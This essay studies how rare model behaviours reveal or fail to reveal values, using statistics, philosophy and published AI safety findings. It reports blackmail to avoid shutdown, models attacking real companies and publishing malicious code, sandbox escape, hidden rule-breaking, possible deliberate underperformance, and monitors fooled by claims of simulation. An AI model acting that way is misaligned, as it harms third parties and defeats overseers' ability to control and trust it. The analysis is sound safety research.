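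On this account, a model that valued deceiving its users would have to show a broad pattern of behavior. It might slant its reports whenever nobody could check the log, avoid questions about invoices it hadn't opened, stick to its story when challenged, and go along with other people's false figures. A false report in one rollout per million barely matches one of these behaviors.

The model, by contrast, may still count as honest despite the lapse. Schwitzgebel decides whether to excuse a departure from a profile by how wide a range of circumstances it is likely to affect and how much those circumstances matter. If Joe is stingy and hides his beer from a guest, he still believes that he has some, because he departs from the profile only with guests who might drink it. A false report that comes up at random once in a million rollouts is an even narrower departure. How much it matters depends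 on what the report is about, so an extremely harmful act could count heavily despite being rare.

The profile for a belief also includes conscious experiences, such as surprise at the empty fridge. Nobody knows whether language models have experiences, so a model may be able to match only part of any profile. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's account. According to its main rival, believing something means having a representation of it in the mind. If values are also representations, counting outputs gives only indirect evidence of them, however many rollouts the tester draws.

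### Traits as distributions

Personality psychologists have a related problem, because even very outgoing people are sometimes quiet. William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution, so describing how extraverted someone is means recording how often they act at each level of extraversion. In *Whole trait theory* (2015), Fleeson and Jayawickreme treat the distribution as one part of a trait and the mechanisms that produce it as the other.

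If a model's honesty is a trait of this kind, the one false report in a million is part of the trait, but it is far out in the tail of the distribution. All the other reports are equally part of the trait.

Rare behavior can also be a poor guide to how a model usually behaves. Suppose the honesty of a model's reports follows a bell curve, and a report counts as false if it falls 4.75 standard deviations below the average, which happens in about one report in a million. A second model with the same average but a 20 percent wider spread would produce false reports about 37 times as often, yet the two would be hard to tell apart in ordinary use. A large ratio between two models' rates of a rare behavior may therefore reflect only a small difference in character.

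Real behavior may not follow a bell curve. If a model's reports are either scrupulous or completely fabricated, with nothing in between, a separate mechanism may produce the fabrications. It would then be misleading to call them the tail of a single distribution of honesty, and the mechanism would be worth studying even if it rarely operates. A distribution alone doesn't identify its causes, so the explanatory part of Fleeson and Jayawickreme's theory is important here.

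### The interpretation that fits best

According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has the beliefs and desires that a good interpretation of all its behavior would attribute to it. *Superficialism about Belief* illustrates how little a system's insides matter on this view. If a figure made of solid balsa wood always acted and reacted exactly like someone with a certain belief, it would have that belief too.

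If one report in a million bookkeeping rollouts is deceptive, we could suppose that the model aims to report honestly and that random sampling occasionally causes it to fail. This fits the record much better than supposing that the model wants to deceive its users, which would explain that one report but not the other 999,999.

A pattern among the hits could change this. Suppose a tester draws ten million rollouts and finds ten false reports, and in all ten the unopened invoice comes from the same supplier. The overall rate is still one in a million, but an interpretation that mentions the supplier explains the pattern better than random error does.

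In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. On their approach, a tester would want evidence from inside the model as well as a count of its outputs.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss the idea that models merely transmit existing content, as photocopiers do. They defend it against one objection by arguing that even new text can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote, but then raise a different problem for it. If the idea is right, a model's rare false report is mainly evidence that people sometimes write false reports, rather than evidence about the model's values.

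### The case for counting rare acts

A rate of one in a million depends on which requests the tester counts. Suppose a company's bookkeeping model handles ten million requests of all kinds and gives ten false reports. The table shows those ten reports as a share of three groups of requests.

| Requests counted | Number | False reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000,000 | 10 | 1 in a million |
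| Requests to check invoices | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Checks in which an honest report would expose the model's own earlier mistake | 20 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The first row includes millions of requests, such as drafting a letter, that gave the model no opportunity to make a false report about invoices. In the third row, the model hides its own mistakes half the time. In general,

P(act) = P(occasion) × P(act | occasion)

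so an act can be very rare only because its occasion is rare. We judge people in the same way. If an official works honestly for 10,000 days and takes a bribe on the only day that anyone offers one, we don't excuse it as a departure from an almost perfect record. We conclude that the record never tested the official's honesty.

The gravity of the act can strengthen this case. Some values affect behavior mainly in extreme situations, so a willingness to let others die for personal gain might make no difference to most of a person's life. Grave acts are also hard to commit by accident, because they usually take planning and leave time to reconsider. If a model invents a total in a report, adjusts the other figures to match and explains the adjustment, that looks more like a plan than a typing error. And if context determines what counts as a suitable proportion, as Manley and Wasserman hold,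 perhaps the required proportion should be lower when the stakes are higher, just as engineers call a bridge unsafe when its chance of collapse is still far below one half.

### The reply

The argument about denominators works only if the tester can describe the occasion without referring to the response. In the third row of the table, a tester could pick out the 20 requests before seeing any answers, and their description has an obvious connection with honesty. In a million rollouts of one fixed prompt, the tester can find a group with a higher rate only by selecting rollouts by their seed or their unlikely first token. Nearly all rollouts that begin with the token that starts a false report contain false reports. But the same method would give a rate near 100 percent for any text the model can produce, including both the speech in praise of fraud and the speech against it. The argument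 from full support would then apply again, and the model would have every value and its opposite.

A description that doesn't mention the response can still mislead if the tester found it by searching the hits for something they had in common. As with prompts found by a search, the tester needs new rollouts to find out whether the shared feature raises the rate.

The more serious an act is, the more harm misjudging the model can do, but the seriousness of the act doesn't make it more likely to come from one of the model's values. A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic act could be a good reason not to deploy a model, even if the act would be an accident.

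The comparison with human planning is also weaker than it looks, because a person who commits an elaborate fraud has usually decided to do so repeatedly, whereas a language model can draw one improbable token and then continue in the way that best fits the text so far. The invented total and the adjusted figures show that the model can deceive, which it may have learned from ordinary stories about fraud.

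People who count rare acts as evidence of a model's values can answer that a model committed to honesty would correct itself in the next sentence. This argument has some force, especially for agents that work through many steps. Suppose a deception requires ten separate decisions, and the model chooses to deceive at each one a quarter of the time. The full deception then has a probability of about one in a million, the same as one that depends on a single one-in-a-million choice and then continues automatically. The first model often starts to deceive but almost always stops before finishing, while the second almost never starts but doesn't recover when it does. Their overall rates are the same, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

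The reply is convincing for isolated hits from a single prompt, but it fails for the model in the third row, which conceals its mistakes half the time when concealment would help it. That pattern is much stronger evidence of a value, though a tester who averages over all requests would report the same rate, one in a million, in both cases.

### Can some prompt make any rare behavior common?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that for any behavior with a nonzero probability, some prompt makes it nearly certain. If a tester found such a prompt for false reports, it might seem that the model had valued deception all along and had only lacked a prompt that brought it out. The proof, however, depends on particular assumptions about the model.

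Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 and 1 for how well behaved it is. They then write the model's probability distribution as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights, because text more typical of one part makes that part more likely to be the source of what follows. A reader who finds three cruel jokes in a letter expects a fourth for the same reason.

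The number β measures how easy the two parts are to tell apart. When the text comes from the ill-behaved part, each sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favor of that part. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

brings the model's average score down to within ε of γ, a negative number that the ill-behaved part's average score never exceeds, or lower.

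Since α appears only inside a logarithm, even an extremely small weight offers little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 in experiments with Llama models. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences for an ill-behaved part with a weight of one in a million, and 4.9 for a weight of one in a billion.

The theorem covers less than "any behavior with a nonzero probability" suggests. It requires the ill-behaved part of the model to score badly on average after every possible prompt, and to remain distinguishable from the well-behaved part as the text gets longer. These conditions describe something like a persistent bad character inside the model. A false report that results from one stray token doesn't meet them. One could call all the rollouts that begin with that token a part of the model, but after a different prompt this part might behave as well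 as the rest. Using the theorem to argue that a rare output reveals a hidden bad character is therefore circular, because the theorem applies only if such a character exists.

Wolf and colleagues could not check the assumption directly, because there is no natural way to divide a real model into such parts, so they fine-tuned models to behave badly and used them as stand-ins for the ill-behaved part. In their main test, of agreeableness, Llama 2 13B chat came to behave like the stand-in after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the model before safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer while separating it more sharply from the model's other behavior.

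Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't identify a model's values. Swapping the two parts gives a similar result for good behavior, so a prompt could also make a mostly cruel model act kindly if a small part of it were persistently kind. In the same model, one prompt can therefore make a trait nearly certain and another can make its opposite nearly certain, just as both can have some probability.

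It also matters how much of the behavior comes from the prompt. A prompt has to supply about 20 bits of evidence to raise a part of the model from a weight of one in a million to even odds, slightly more than the 18.5 bits of selection in keeping the best of a million answers. If the prompt consists of several sentences of falsified accounts, the model's false report may be little more than a continuation of the example. If the prompt only describes a situation in which an honest report would expose the model's mistake, the dishonesty has to come from the model.

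## How can a random slip be told from a stable but rarely triggered disposition?

As the bookkeeping example showed, a rate of one false report in a million can come from slips that could happen on any prompt or from a consistent response to a few unusual prompts. To tell which, a tester needs to run further experiments on the false report that turned up.

### Two models with the same failure rate

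Model A misbehaves with probability one in a million on every prompt. Model B always misbehaves on one prompt in a million and never on any other. A tester who draws a million prompts at random and samples one answer to each can't tell A from B. Each new prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing misbehavior from either model, so the expected number of cases is one for both, and any given number is equally likely for both. Drawing a billion prompts wouldn't help, because either model would misbehave about 1,000 times.

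To separate them, the tester can take the prompt that produced the hit and sample it 1,000 more times. Model A gives 0.001 further hits on average, so the tester will almost certainly see none, while Model B gives 1,000. Even one rerun is strong evidence, because B repeats the behavior with certainty and A does so once in a million tries. The extra 1,000 rollouts make the test only 0.1% larger.

Spending the million rollouts on 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 rollouts each, is a bad way to look for B. It makes no difference for A, since every rollout carries the same risk, and the chance of at least one hit is still 63 percent. But B misbehaves only if one of its rare bad prompts is among the 1,000, so about 999 in 1,000 such tests would find nothing wrong with it. The remaining test would get 1,000 hits and put the failure rate at one in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high.

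The general rule is the law of total variance, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies to repeated sampling. With n random prompts and K rollouts of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

(variance of p between prompts) / n + (average of p × (1 − p)) / (nK)

where p is a prompt's elicitation probability. More rollouts per prompt shrink only the second term. For B the second term is already zero, because each prompt always gives the same result, so everything after the first rollout of each prompt is wasted.

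A rerun can also mislead. If the judge misreads something in the prompt, such as an odd invoice number, it may raise the same false alarm every time and make a harmless model look like B.

### How often a hit repeats

Real models fall between A and B, and a useful measure of where they fall is the recurrence rate, the probability that a prompt which has just produced a hit will produce another when the tester runs it again. Prompts with a high elicitation probability are more likely to have produced the hit in the first place, so each prompt counts in proportion to p:

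recurrence rate = (average of p²) / (average of p)

The recurrence rate is one in a million for A and 1 for B. If half of a model's rare failures were slips spread evenly over all prompts and the other half came from a few prompts that always fail, the rate would be about one half.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) provides enough data to calculate a recurrence rate, the chance that a behavior seen in one run will appear in another run with the same model and prompt. The behavior is over-alignment, in which a model's safety training interferes with legitimate legal work. Five models answered each prompt three times. The behavior never appeared in 81.1 percent of the combinations of model and prompt, appeared once in 8.2 percent, twice in 4.7 percent and all three times in 6.0 percent. The average rate is therefore 11.9 percent, but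 the recurrence rate, calculated by comparing runs in pairs, is about 64 percent. Most hits were neither pure chance nor a fixed response to the prompt.

The paper attributes about three quarters of the variance to differences between the combinations and 27 percent to chance. That overstates the differences, because an average of three runs is noisy and some of the noise gets counted as real differences. Correcting for this lowers their share to about 59 percent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) warns of the same error in tests that reword a prompt. With 100 rollouts per wording, chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points. At that maximum, the highest and lowest measured rates among 25 equally risky wordings would typically differ by about 20 points.

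### The same request in other words

Some differences between wordings are far too large to be noise. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to get round safeguards. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The table shows the results for one request, about the spread of prejudice.

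| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 0.45 |

For Llama, a change of wording that kept the meaning raised the probability from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28, a factor of about two million. The 10⁻⁷ estimate comes only from importance sampling and could be much too low. Even if it were 100 times too low, the increase would be more than 20,000-fold.

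The harmful answer was rare for the original wording, but how rare it is for the request overall depends on how people phrase it. If users were equally likely to choose the original or any of its 25 rewordings, the riskiest version alone would bring the average rate of harmful answers to at least 1 in 93. If only one user in 10,000 chose that version, it would still add about 200 times the original wording's rate to the average.

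There is no neutral way to decide which wordings to count. Even giving them all equal weight depends on which ones the researcher listed. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise say that no canonical sampling distribution exists for their test environments. They gave the model a conflict between goals in 75 percent of their runs, partly because they expected more unsanctioned behavior there. The wordings that matter for predicting harm are those users actually type.

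The experiment also shows a weakness in rerunning only the original prompt. If a tester had happened to see Llama's harmful answer to the original wording and then run the same prompt 1,000 more times, they would almost certainly have seen no more harmful answers and called the first one a slip. Yet the model readily gives such answers when the request is phrased differently. Its refusal seems to have depended on the exact wording, since a few synonyms were enough to remove it. So if a hit doesn't repeat, the tester still needs to try other wordings before ruling out a disposition.

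Angell and colleagues conclude that an estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to behavior in deployment, but estimates for many wordings did much better. The team used 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings to predict how likely the worst of the remaining 70 percent was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were close.

### Resampling from the middle of a rollout

Rerunning a prompt shows whether the behavior comes back, but not at what point in the rollout it became very likely. To find that point, a tester can cut a rollout partway through and have the model continue from there many times.

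This separates the two deceptive models described earlier. One chooses to deceive a quarter of the time at each of ten points, while the other makes a single one-in-a-million choice to deceive and then continues automatically. The table shows how likely each model is to complete the deception from different points.

| Continue from | Ten separate choices | One choice |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
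| After the first deceptive choice | 1 in 262,000 | almost certain |
| After the fifth | 1 in 1,000 | almost certain |
| After the eighth | 1 in 16 | almost certain |

A hundred continuations from just after the first deceptive choice would settle which model the tester has.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use the technique to test whether the reason a model gives for an act is what drives it. In their scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. The team collected 20 rollouts that ended in blackmail from each of four open models that reason in writing before they act. For every sentence of the reasoning, they had the model continue 100 times from that point. A judge sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

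The researchers then compared what happened when a sentence was present with what happened when the model wrote something different in its place. The model often brought the deleted idea back a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and counted the attempts as a measure of the sentence's resilience. To measure the sentence's effect on the outcome, they used only continuations in which the idea never returned.

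Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival comes before ethics, were the least resilient kind in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their absence changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes that started equally likely, a divergence of that size in nats would shift each probability by two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues infer that the talk of survival is closer to a rationalization of the blackmail than to a cause of it.

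They call this a null finding from one scenario that doesn't settle whether current models act to preserve themselves. Deleting every sentence about survival also leaves the threat of the wipe in the prompt, where it can still influence the plan even if the model never mentions it. An experiment to test the motive would remove the threat from the prompt.

The team also edited the model's reasoning by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical objections. Handwritten sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model had itself produced at that point in its reasoning lowered the rate much more, in some cases to zero. A tester who tried only handwritten objections might wrongly conclude that the model was indifferent to them.

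Resampling can show that good behavior was a fluke. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In one, an internal research model recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, the model stood down in only 5.5 percent of the replays. Someone who read only the original transcript might conclude that the model stands down once it understands the situation.

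The model's chance of stopping during a longer run depends on whether its successive decisions are independent. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94 percent of the time. If a model that continues once is likely to continue every time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Replaying a transcript with other models helps show how much the earlier text contributed to an act. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, while three other models did so 0 to 13 percent of the time. If the earlier text had made the attack the natural next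 step for any model, the others should have attacked about as often. The 83 percent isn't the rate for the whole task, because it doesn't account for how often Mythos 5 would reach that point.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Resampling can also be applied to a model's errors in general. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program that appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference, ask whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They split the error on each question into two parts:

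error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For a behavior that either happens or doesn't, this is nearly the recurrence rate under another name. Let the correct outcome be that the behavior never happens. With squared error, a prompt with elicitation probability p has an error of p, of which p² is bias² and p × (1 − p) is variance. Over a set of prompts,

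error-incoherence = 1 − (average of p²) / (average of p) = 1 − recurrence rate

Model B scores 0, and model A scores almost exactly 1.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, which was the study's clearest result. When the team split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but considerably less consistent, so the effect wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

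Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't show how large the remaining error is or what purpose it serves. A model whose errors were almost all variance could still pursue a harmful goal through the small remainder. A broken model that always gave the same answer would also count as perfectly coherent. In reply, the team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

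Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements by Hägele and colleagues but not their conclusion for policy. The study shows how consistently a model's answers cluster relative to a benchmark's labels, but it does not show whether the model has a goal or what that goal is. Besides erratic behavior and the pursuit of a wrong goal, Kinne describes a third kind of failure, epistemic drift, in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass the usual checks while moving steadily away from the truth. Where the correct answers are known, drift would show up as bias, so the objection is strongest for open-ended work without an answer key. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to tasks with well-defined targets.

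The bookkeeping model shows that we can't tell whether errors serve a purpose from their consistency alone. A model that always misreads one supplier's date format, and so always reports an unopened invoice as a duplicate, has an error-incoherence of 0 but no motive. A model that hides its own mistakes on half of the occasions when an honest report would expose them has an error-incoherence of one half, even though all its false reports serve the same purpose. The study also provides little evidence about one-in-a-million behavior, because 30 samples per question are only enough to measure common errors.

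### Signs of a disposition

A tester can first check whether the behavior recurs, then whether it persists when the prompt is reworded. If the false report comes back every time but disappears when the tester renames a file, the model has a narrow quirk. If it persists with new file names, new phrasing and different invoices, the cause is something broader in the situation. The misread date would pass both checks, though, since it recurs under any wording that doesn't change the date.

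The date error is not sensitive to relevant reasons. A model that conceals its mistakes should report honestly much more often when it has no mistake to conceal, whereas the date error would be just as common. The tester can therefore change one reason at a time, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and check whether the behavior's frequency changes. A slip like model A's would stay equally likely.

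Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on its incidents, including one in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In replays of the original transcript, the model acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate at about 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behavior depended on whether it seemed to have permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real.

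Mythos 5 reacted differently in the incident in which it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library after repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger signs of a real network, given just before it committed to the plan, raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent, though it should have fallen if the belief in a simulation had been driving the upload. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

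The last sign is coherent follow-through, meaning the model keeps working toward the same end despite obstacles. Mythos 5 decided on the upload within its first 70 actions and published the package after about 1,400. In between, it tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number to register with, and briefly searched for money to pay for one. One unlucky token doesn't explain this persistence, because the model had hundreds of chances to turn back.

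Part of the persistence may come from the earlier transcript, since a model tends to continue whatever its context already contains. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays if the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40 percent if three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. A replay that begins late in a transcript includes all the earlier misconduct, so good evidence of follow-through has to include fresh runs. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation and started the model from the beginning, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act roughly 80 percent of the time. The influence of one unlucky transcript can't explain that result, although the rate may be different on real systems.

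## How should very small probabilities enter a risk estimate?

A developer who knows how often a model misbehaves, and roughly why, can estimate how much harm to expect. The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = p × N × m × H

Here p is the probability that one rollout shows the behavior, N is the number of rollouts, m is the chance that the safeguards miss it, and H is the average harm when they do.

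Suppose a chatbot answers 2.5 billion messages a day and gives dangerous advice once in a million answers. That makes 2,500 dangerous answers a day. If an output filter misses one in ten, 250 of them reach users. If each does $200 of damage on average, the expected harm is $50,000 a day.

For an agent, p may be a rate per action. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a task and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1 percent. A company that runs 500 such tasks a day should expect about five failures daily. If it mistook the rate per action for a rate per task, it would expect one failure every five and a half years.

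The estimate of p may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the chatbot's developer thinks that 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely values. Their average is 3.7 in a million, which gives 9,250 dangerous answers a day, compared with 2,500 for the middle value alone. Nine tenths of the 9,250 comes from the possibility that p is 1 in 100,000, so the highest value affects the estimate far more than the middle one. Finding no dangerous answers in a test doesn't justify setting p to zero. After a million rollouts without a hit, the 95 percent upper bound is three in a million, which still allows 7,500 dangerous answers a day.

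Expected harm also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. An average of $50,000 a day could come from 250 daily errors that cost $200 each, or from a one-in-a-million chance each day of a $50 billion disaster. A company can pay compensation for the small errors but not for the disaster, so a useful risk estimate gives the probability of the worst outcomes separately.

### When failures are not independent

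The product p × N gives the right average even if failures come in clusters, but clustering makes the worst days much worse. If the chatbot's dangerous answers are independent, about 95 percent of days will have between 2,400 and 2,600 of them. Suppose instead that the model gives dangerous advice only when a message contains a certain garbled data format, and that on one day in 1,000 a faulty app puts that format into 2.5 million messages. The average is still 2,500 failures a day, but all 2.5 million happen on that one day. A developer who watched the service for a month would have a 97 percent chance of seeing no failures.

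Copies of a model have the same weights, so a trigger that affects one copy will probably affect the others. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing, and they fail independently, about ten will fail, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 20,000. If they all respond to the same trigger, there is a 99 percent chance that none fails and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The shared trigger is much worse for an organization that can cope with ten failures but not with 1,000. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the shared trigger is better, because it reduces the chance of any failure from nearly 100 percent to 1 percent.

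Clustering within one task has a similar effect. If an agent that goes wrong once usually goes wrong 100 times in the same task, a rate of one in a million actions means that about 1 task in 10,000 fails, instead of 1 in 100, but each failure is correspondingly worse.

Users who can retry also change the estimate. Someone who wants a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 rollouts has a 63 percent chance of getting it in 10,000 tries. The retries count toward N, and they also raise H, because a person who has searched for an answer is more likely to use it than one who received it by accident. VentureBeat's *anthropic vs openai red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes adversarial coding tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in which the success rate rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate with a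 hundred would have been 99 percent, so treating retries as independent can overstate how much they help.

Safeguards can fail in the same cases as the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports which monitors would have caught the Claude models that attacked real systems. The new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that misses 1 percent of misbehavior on average might miss nearly all misbehavior of this kind. In the formula, m must therefore be the miss rate for the failures counted in p, which may be very different from the miss rate on a general test.

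### Why the cause changes the estimate

Multiplying an average rate by an average harm assumes that the model is no more likely to misbehave where misbehavior is costly. In general, over all the situations a model meets,

average of (p × H) = (average of p) × (average of H) + covariance of p and H

The covariance is positive if the model misbehaves more often in situations where misbehavior does more damage.

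Suppose 1 task in 10,000 gives an agent control of something critical, where misbehavior costs $1 million, while misbehavior in any other task costs $10. The agent misbehaves in 1 task in a million overall. The table shows how the expected harm depends on why the agent misbehaves.

| Cause of the behavior | Expected harm per million tasks |
|---|---|
| A slip, equally likely in any task | $110 |
| A rare trigger unrelated to the stakes | $110 |
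| The same trigger, after people have made it 100 times more common | $11,000 |
| A tendency to misbehave only in critical tasks | $1,000,000 |

An ordinary test would measure the same rate for the slip, the undiscovered trigger and the tendency that appears only in critical tasks, although their expected harms differ by a factor of about 9,000.

The cause also determines which safeguards work. If a company runs every task twice and compares the results, it will catch almost every slip, because two slips in the same task are extremely unlikely. The comparison will miss the mistakes of a model that always responds to a trigger, because the model will make the same mistake both times. The company can guard against misbehavior in critical tasks by keeping the agent away from critical systems, but this would do little to reduce the total number of slips.

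Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) makes a similar distinction for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026. A model with coherent misalignment behaves like a single agent with bad aims in most situations, though it may hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment has bad aims only in particular, perhaps very rare, situations. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous, partly because such a model would recognize and use its best opportunities to do harm. The situations that trigger context-dependent misalignment might never include such an opportunity. Anthropic expects them to do so rarely, but admits that situations that trigger bad behavior may also tend to offer good opportunities for harm, which would make the covariance positive.

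Coherent misalignment should be easier to find, because almost any test could reveal it, unless a model deliberately misbehaved so rarely that testers seldom saw it. Anthropic tested whether models could act this rarely by asking them to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do it when the prompt contained an obvious source of random numbers and a method for using them. In more realistic settings, the rate fell to zero for every model tested. Mythos Preview did worse than the older models, and Anthropic thinks it unlikely, but possible, that the model underperformed on purpose.

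### What the published rates count

Anthropic's published rates of misbehavior range from less than one in a million to 80 percent, largely because they have different denominators. The three lowest rates in the table are for early versions of Mythos Preview and come from the risk update and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The sandbox figures come from a test described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The two highest rates come from Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident.

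| Rate | Behavior counted | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Clear cover-ups that monitoring brought to light | Transcripts from Claude Code, a programming tool |
| Below 1 in 500,000 | Dishonesty about rule-breaking, or attempts to hide it | Completions in internal use |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | Actions the model seemed to know were forbidden and tried to conceal | Interactions in internal testing |
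| 0.6 to 1.6 percent | Clear misuse of something outside the sandbox by four recent models, including Opus 5.5 | Scenarios designed to tempt the model |
| 21 to 32 percent | Looking or reaching outside the sandbox, same four models | The same scenarios |
| About 30 percent | Harmful acts by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Runs of one simulated incident |
| About 80 percent | Severely harmful acts by Mythos 5 | Runs of the same simulated incident |

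The limit for completions is much looser than the limit for transcripts, though the two figures are similar. A completion is one stretch of model output, and a transcript from an agent usually contains many. If a transcript has 50 completions on average, a limit of 1 in 500,000 completions allows cover-ups in 1 transcript in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit for Claude Code transcripts. The two don't conflict, because both are upper limits and may cover different kinds of use.

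The monitoring figures also depend on how much the monitors catch. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use works in two stages, and the second discards 95 percent of what the first flags, so researchers see about 30 summaries a week. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of bad behavior in a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. With so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share it passes on runs from 28 to 99 percent, so the true number of cases could be more than three times the number found, even before counting what the first stage misses. According to the system card, cover-ups may be more common in settings where the possibility of a cover-up is more obvious.

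The sandbox test, Siren, has a very different denominator. It contains more than 1,700 scenarios in which an agent gets a routine task in a deliberately flawed sandbox, and something outside would help it finish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), some tasks are impossible to complete from inside, and Anthropic states that the rates don't estimate how often this happens in real use. That estimate would require knowing how often real tasks offer a similar temptation. If 1 task in 10,000 did, and a model exploited it 1.6 percent of the time, the overall rate would be 1.6 in a million tasks.

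The rate at which models reach outside the sandbox is also easy to confuse with the rate at which they misuse what is there. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) lists Mythos 5 as having gone "rogue" 25.8 percent of the time and the recent models 0.6 to 1.6 percent. These are rates of misuse. The recent models looked or reached outside the sandbox roughly 20 times as often, though most of those cases did not end in clear misuse.

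Both rates fell sharply when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules. Recent models then reached outside the sandbox in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer. When the rules were combined with a tool for reporting flaws and a filter that checks each command, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5, but Anthropic had tuned the filter on the same scenarios. The models also often suspected they were being tested. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 67 percent of scenarios, according to Infobae, and Anthropic can't tell whether the suspicion made the models behave better.

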